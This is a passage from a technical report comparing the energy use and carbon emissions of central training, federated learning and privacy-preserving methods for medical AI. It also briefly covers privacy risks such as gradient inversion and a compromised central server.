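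Wright and colleagues deliberately chose badly matched machines, so most federations would waste less. A site could also release its GPUs between rounds, but on a shared cluster it would have to queue for them again each time. Mehboob and Zink instead let nearby sites average their updates together before sending them further. In a simulation with 100 sites, their system used up to 3.9 times less energy than one with a single central server, but a federation of four hospitals would gain much less.

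Training needs extra rounds mostly when the sites have different kinds of data, because the sites' models drift apart between averaging steps. In *A First Look into the Carbon Footprint of Federated Learning*, Qiu, Parcollet and colleagues (2021) found that one image-recognition task took 180 rounds when every device had a similar mix of images and 580 when the mixes differed.

Training for longer in each round reduces communication but can increase computing. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from one local pass per round to five cut the number of rounds from 339 to 114. But total passes rose from 339 to 570, and emissions rose by about 60%. On a smaller image task where communication caused most of the emissions, the same change more than halved them.

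### Comparisons with central training

Qiu and colleagues trained models to the same accuracy centrally, on a server with an NVIDIA V100 GPU, and by federation, on small NVIDIA Jetson boards that drew less than 10 W each. The table gives emissions on the British grid when data differed between clients, with a PUE of 1.67 for the central server. The ranges cover two kinds of board and several training methods, excluding one method that never reached the target accuracy.

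| Task | Central | Federated | Federated ÷ central |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small images) | 1.3 g | 95–304 g | About 70–230 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 0.3 g | 12–65 g | About 40–220 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 457 g | 757–2,435 g | 1.7–5.3 |
| Speech Commands (single words) | 5.0 g | 7–66 g | 1.4–13 |
| Common Voice Italian (speech) | 145 g | 137–140 g | 0.95–0.97 |

The hundredfold differences come from tiny jobs in which communication used far more energy than training. In one CIFAR10 run, the boards used 19 Wh for training, compared with 2.7 Wh for the central server, but communication added about 950 Wh. Qiu and colleagues estimated the communication energy by multiplying the power of a router and an idle board by the time each transfer would take at typical national internet speeds. A hospital with a fast connection would finish the transfers sooner, so computing would make up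 a larger share of its total energy use.

The result for Italian speech is less favourable to federation than it looks. In a central data centre with an efficient PUE of 1.11, emissions from central training fall to 96 g, and federation emits over 40% more. The federated run also started from a model already trained centrally on part of the data, and its figure excludes the energy used for that training.

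Hospitals would normally use servers with full-sized GPUs, and these servers need cooling, while the boards do not. Qiu and colleagues expect a federation of institutions to use about as much energy for training as central training does, plus the energy for communication, if each institution's data resemble the whole. Hospitals have different scanners and patients, so they may still need extra rounds of training.

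Cao tested federations of this kind on Microsoft's cloud, with three tasks that included detecting pneumonia in images. He estimated energy use from the chips' thermal design power and load. Federated training emitted slightly more than central training with 1.2 or 12 GB of data, but less with 120 GB, where central training used a larger cluster. When he included the energy used to copy and store the data centrally, federated training emitted less in every case.

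Copying and storing data account for a significant share of energy use only when the training job is small. By Cao's figures, sending 120 GB over the internet uses 7.2 kWh, and keeping three copies on solid-state drives for a year uses another 3.8 kWh. By comparison, the 64-GPU training run from the worked example uses 18,432 kWh.

In other comparisons, unequal conditions can easily decide the result. *Quantifying energy and accuracy trade-offs of federated learning on wearable health devices* simulated a federation that used less energy than central training, but only because it did 4.5 times less computing, and it failed to learn the task. *Towards Energy Impact on AI-Powered 6G IoT Networks* (2026) used CodeCarbon and also found lower energy use with federation, but the two methods ran on different hardware. *On Electric Vehicle Energy Demand Forecasting and the Effect of Federated Learning*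 (2026) measured computing energy but not network energy. Its lighter federated configuration used up to 68% less energy than its heavier one, so a federation's settings can matter as much as the decision to federate.

### Healthcare experiments in 2025 and 2026

The most realistic of the recent healthcare experiments measured time, not energy. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) connected university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig to train a model that outlines tumours in microscope images. They used public images, so the trial tested the hospitals' networks without putting patients' data at risk. One pass took 69.6 seconds across three GPUs, compared with 90.4 seconds for the pooled data. The researchers call federation more efficient on this basis.

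Energy use also depends on the number of GPUs. Federated training ran three GPUs for 69.6 seconds, or 209 GPU-seconds, which is 2.3 times the pooled figure. Training separately on each hospital's images took 104 GPU-seconds in total, so the GPUs probably spent the other 105 communicating or waiting. If they drew 30% of full power during that time, federated training used about 1.5 times as much energy per pass as pooled training. This estimate assumes that pooled training used the same type of GPU, and it leaves out the coordinating server.

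Raggio, Skupien and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Federated Learning via Adaptive Encoder Freezing for MRI-to-CT Conversion*, tracked energy use with CodeCarbon. They trained five models to turn MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, using data from four hospitals. Each run used between 4.0 and 7.8 kWh. The researchers then stopped training the encoder, the part of the network that analyses the MRI scan, once it had changed little for three rounds. This cut energy use by 9–23% without making the images less accurate. The four hospitals were simulated on a single machine with one A100, so the readings leave out internet traffic and differences in hospital hardware. The study also had no centralised training run for comparison.

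Bhardwaj and Sumangali (2026), in *CB-GFL*, simulated hospitals on one machine and calculated emissions from power and running time. Their system gives each training round a carbon budget and favours hospitals that contribute the most patient records per gram of carbon. It would often leave out hospitals on coal-heavy grids, so the model would learn less about their patients. Arputharaj, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Green Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client and Time Slot Scheduling*, let sites wait for cleaner hours and use a fairness rule to divide the carbon budget. In simulations with real carbon intensities, their scheduler produced more accurate models than schedulers that ignored the option to wait, especially when the budget was tight.

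Better measurements would need energy meters at every site. *Performance Benchmarking of Federated Learning Frameworks for Medical Image Classification* (2026) recorded GPU use and network traffic over 81 runs, but its running times do not separate training from communication.

### When federation emits less

Let *k* be the energy federated training needs, divided by the energy central training needs. Federation has lower operational emissions when:

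k < (central carbon intensity × central PUE) ÷ (hospitals' average carbon intensity × hospitals' PUE)

The hospitals' average carbon intensity should be weighted by electricity use. Suppose it is 300 g/kWh, and the only permitted central site is on a 600 g/kWh grid. At equal PUEs, federation emits less carbon if *k* is below 2. If the hospitals may use a central site at 30 g/kWh, *k* would have to be below 0.1 for federation to emit less. The table applies this comparison to the 64-GPU run, with a PUE of 1.2 everywhere.

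| Where training takes place | Operational emissions |
|---|---|
| Central site at 600 g/kWh | 11.1 tonnes |
| Hospitals at 300 g/kWh, k = 2 | 11.1 tonnes |
| Hospitals at 300 g/kWh, k = 1.5 | 8.3 tonnes |
| Hospitals at 300 g/kWh, k = 1 | 5.5 tonnes |
| Central site at 30 g/kWh | 0.55 tonnes |

On similar hardware, *k* will rarely be much below 1, because the hospitals together have to do the same amount of training. No realistic improvement in federated learning would therefore bring its emissions below those of the 30 g/kWh site. Finding out whether the hospitals can lawfully use such a site could save more carbon than tuning the federation.

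Less efficient hospital buildings make federation harder to justify. If the hospitals' PUE is 1.6 and the central site's is 1.2, the limit for the 600 g/kWh site falls from 2 to 1.5, which is about the value estimated for the German trial.

If the hospitals bought 64 GPUs for one ten-day run each year and left them idle otherwise, the hardware's embodied emissions would exceed the emissions from electricity in any row of the table. At the Kuma cluster's rate of 23 g per GPU-hour, the embodied emissions would come to 12.9 tonnes a year. Federation makes more sense when hospitals already have GPUs with spare capacity.

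Wright and colleagues describe AIRR-BRIDGE, a project that is connecting secure research environments at King's College London and the Alan Turing Institute to national supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The data move to a separate machine but remain under the original environment's controls. South-west England's grid is not especially clean, so any carbon saving in Bristol would come mainly from better hardware and fuller use of it.

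A hospital can also hand over only part of the training. Frohlich, Vlaar and Thamsen (2026), in *Could Model Partitioning Make Federated Learning More Sustainable?*, split image models between a client's GPU and a server's. The client ran the first layers and sent the results, with the images' labels, to the server, which ran the rest. For the largest model, this cut the client GPU's measured energy use by 76%. Using average carbon intensities, they calculated that a client in South Wales, at 341 g/kWh, would halve total emissions by sharing the work with a London server at 172 g/kWh, while a client in southern Scotland, at 2 g/kWh, would save almost nothing.

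Splitting the model reduces privacy somewhat, because the first layers' outputs can still contain much of the original image. It also sends far more data than ordinary federation, up to 400 times as much when the client keeps only the first block of layers. The energy readings cover only the GPUs.

### Public, de-identified and synthetic data

Researchers can do most of the training on public data in a region with a low-carbon grid, then fine-tune the model inside the hospital. If 95% of the 64-GPU run's electricity came from a 30 g/kWh grid and the last 5% from the hospital's 300 g/kWh grid, the run would emit about 800 kg, instead of the 5.5 tonnes from training entirely in the hospital. If a suitable public model already exists, fine-tuning it in the hospital adds only about 280 kg.

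This method keeps all patient data in the hospital, and the fine-tuned model can stay there too. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* (Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues, 2025) recommends fine-tuning existing models to reduce training energy, although the 40% saving in its example is hypothetical. Babendererde and colleagues' tumour model started from one trained on ordinary photographs. The method works less well when the public data differ too much from the hospital's, as may happen with a rare disease.

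De-identification removes names and other identifying details so that data can move to a site with cleaner electricity. It uses very little energy compared with training a large model, but the privacy protection is weaker, as researchers showed by matching brain scans to faces. Privacy law usually still applies to data that could be linked back to a patient.

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A generator model must first learn from the real records, usually on the hospital's grid. *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025), which used synthetic images of the retina, estimated the generator's footprint from the GPU's rated power and training time. If the carbon intensity of electricity is 300 g/kWh at the hospital and 30 g/kWh at an outside site, moving one training job saves carbon only if the generator used less than 90% as much energy as that job. Reusing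 the synthetic data for many models spreads the generator's emissions over more jobs. The generator can also memorise and reproduce real patients' records, so synthetic records are not automatically anonymous.

### Protected hardware and encrypted computation

Protected hardware, also called confidential computing, keeps data encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside a part of the machine that the cloud company cannot read. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured its effect on language models running on B200s. The GPUs processed 1–3% less in the same time with careful configuration, and 30–40% less with standard software settings. Their power draw did not change, so each answer took roughly 40–70% more energy with the standard settings.

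Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. Their low figures are for inference, and work that sends a lot of encrypted data between GPUs, such as large training runs, could lose more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier research that found transfers between the main processor and the GPU to be an important source of delay. The hospital must also trust the chip makers, since a flaw in the hardware could expose the data.

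With fully homomorphic encryption, the hospital doesn't need to trust the outside computer. The hospital encrypts the data, the computer does arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, and only the hospital can decrypt the answer. *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) found that inference took 100 times as much energy as ordinary computing for simple linear models and about 100,000 times as much for neural networks. Training took at least 100,000 times as much.

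Secure multiparty computation splits the data into random-looking shares and gives each to a different computer. The computers work out the answer together, but none can read the data unless they collude. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) measured the energy a small neural network needed to classify one heart recording. Homomorphic encryption took 20 Wh, and multiparty computation with two computers took 0.31–0.48 Wh, depending on the network speed. Differential privacy, which adds random noise instead of encrypting the data, took about 0.001 Wh.

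The next table compares inference by each method on a 30 g/kWh grid with ordinary inference in a hospital at 300 g/kWh. For two-party computation, the differential-privacy figure stands in for ordinary computing.

| Method | Energy, compared with ordinary computing | Emissions, compared with the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware, well configured | 1.01–1.03 times | About 0.1 times |
| Protected hardware, standard settings | 1.4–1.7 times | 0.14–0.17 times |
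| Two-party computation | About 280–430 times | 28–43 times |
| Homomorphic encryption, linear model | 100 times | 10 times |
| Homomorphic encryption, neural network | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

Protected hardware is the only one of these methods that saves carbon when work moves to the cleaner grid. Even the 44-fold difference between the cleanest and dirtiest grids in the worked example could not offset the extra energy needed to run a neural network under homomorphic encryption. Encrypted computation may still be worthwhile for a small, highly sensitive calculation, but not as a way to cut emissions.

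### What models and updates can reveal

Federated learning keeps the original records in place, but the model updates it shares contain information about them. In a gradient inversion attack, an attacker who sees an update starts with a random image, calculates the update it would produce and adjusts the image until the two updates match. The result can resemble a real training image, especially if the update came from only a few images. Bhardwaj and Sumangali list this attack among the remaining risks in healthcare federations.

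Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates. It protects individual hospitals better in a large federation than in a small one. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's exactly. With three, each can recover the sum of the other two updates.

Secure aggregation does not protect the finished model, which can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data or reproduce parts of that record. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting each record's influence on the model and adding noise during training. The noise can make the model less accurate, particularly when there are few patients, and the model may need more training to reach the same accuracy. The 0.001 Wh figure for inference does not include that extra training.

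The software that connects the hospitals can create a more direct risk. In one mode of Babendererde and colleagues' system, the central server sends commands that the hospitals' computers run directly. This makes the system easy to set up, but an attacker who took over the server might be able to make those computers send out patient records. Hospitals can reduce the risk by allowing only commands they have checked in advance and restricting what their computers can send.
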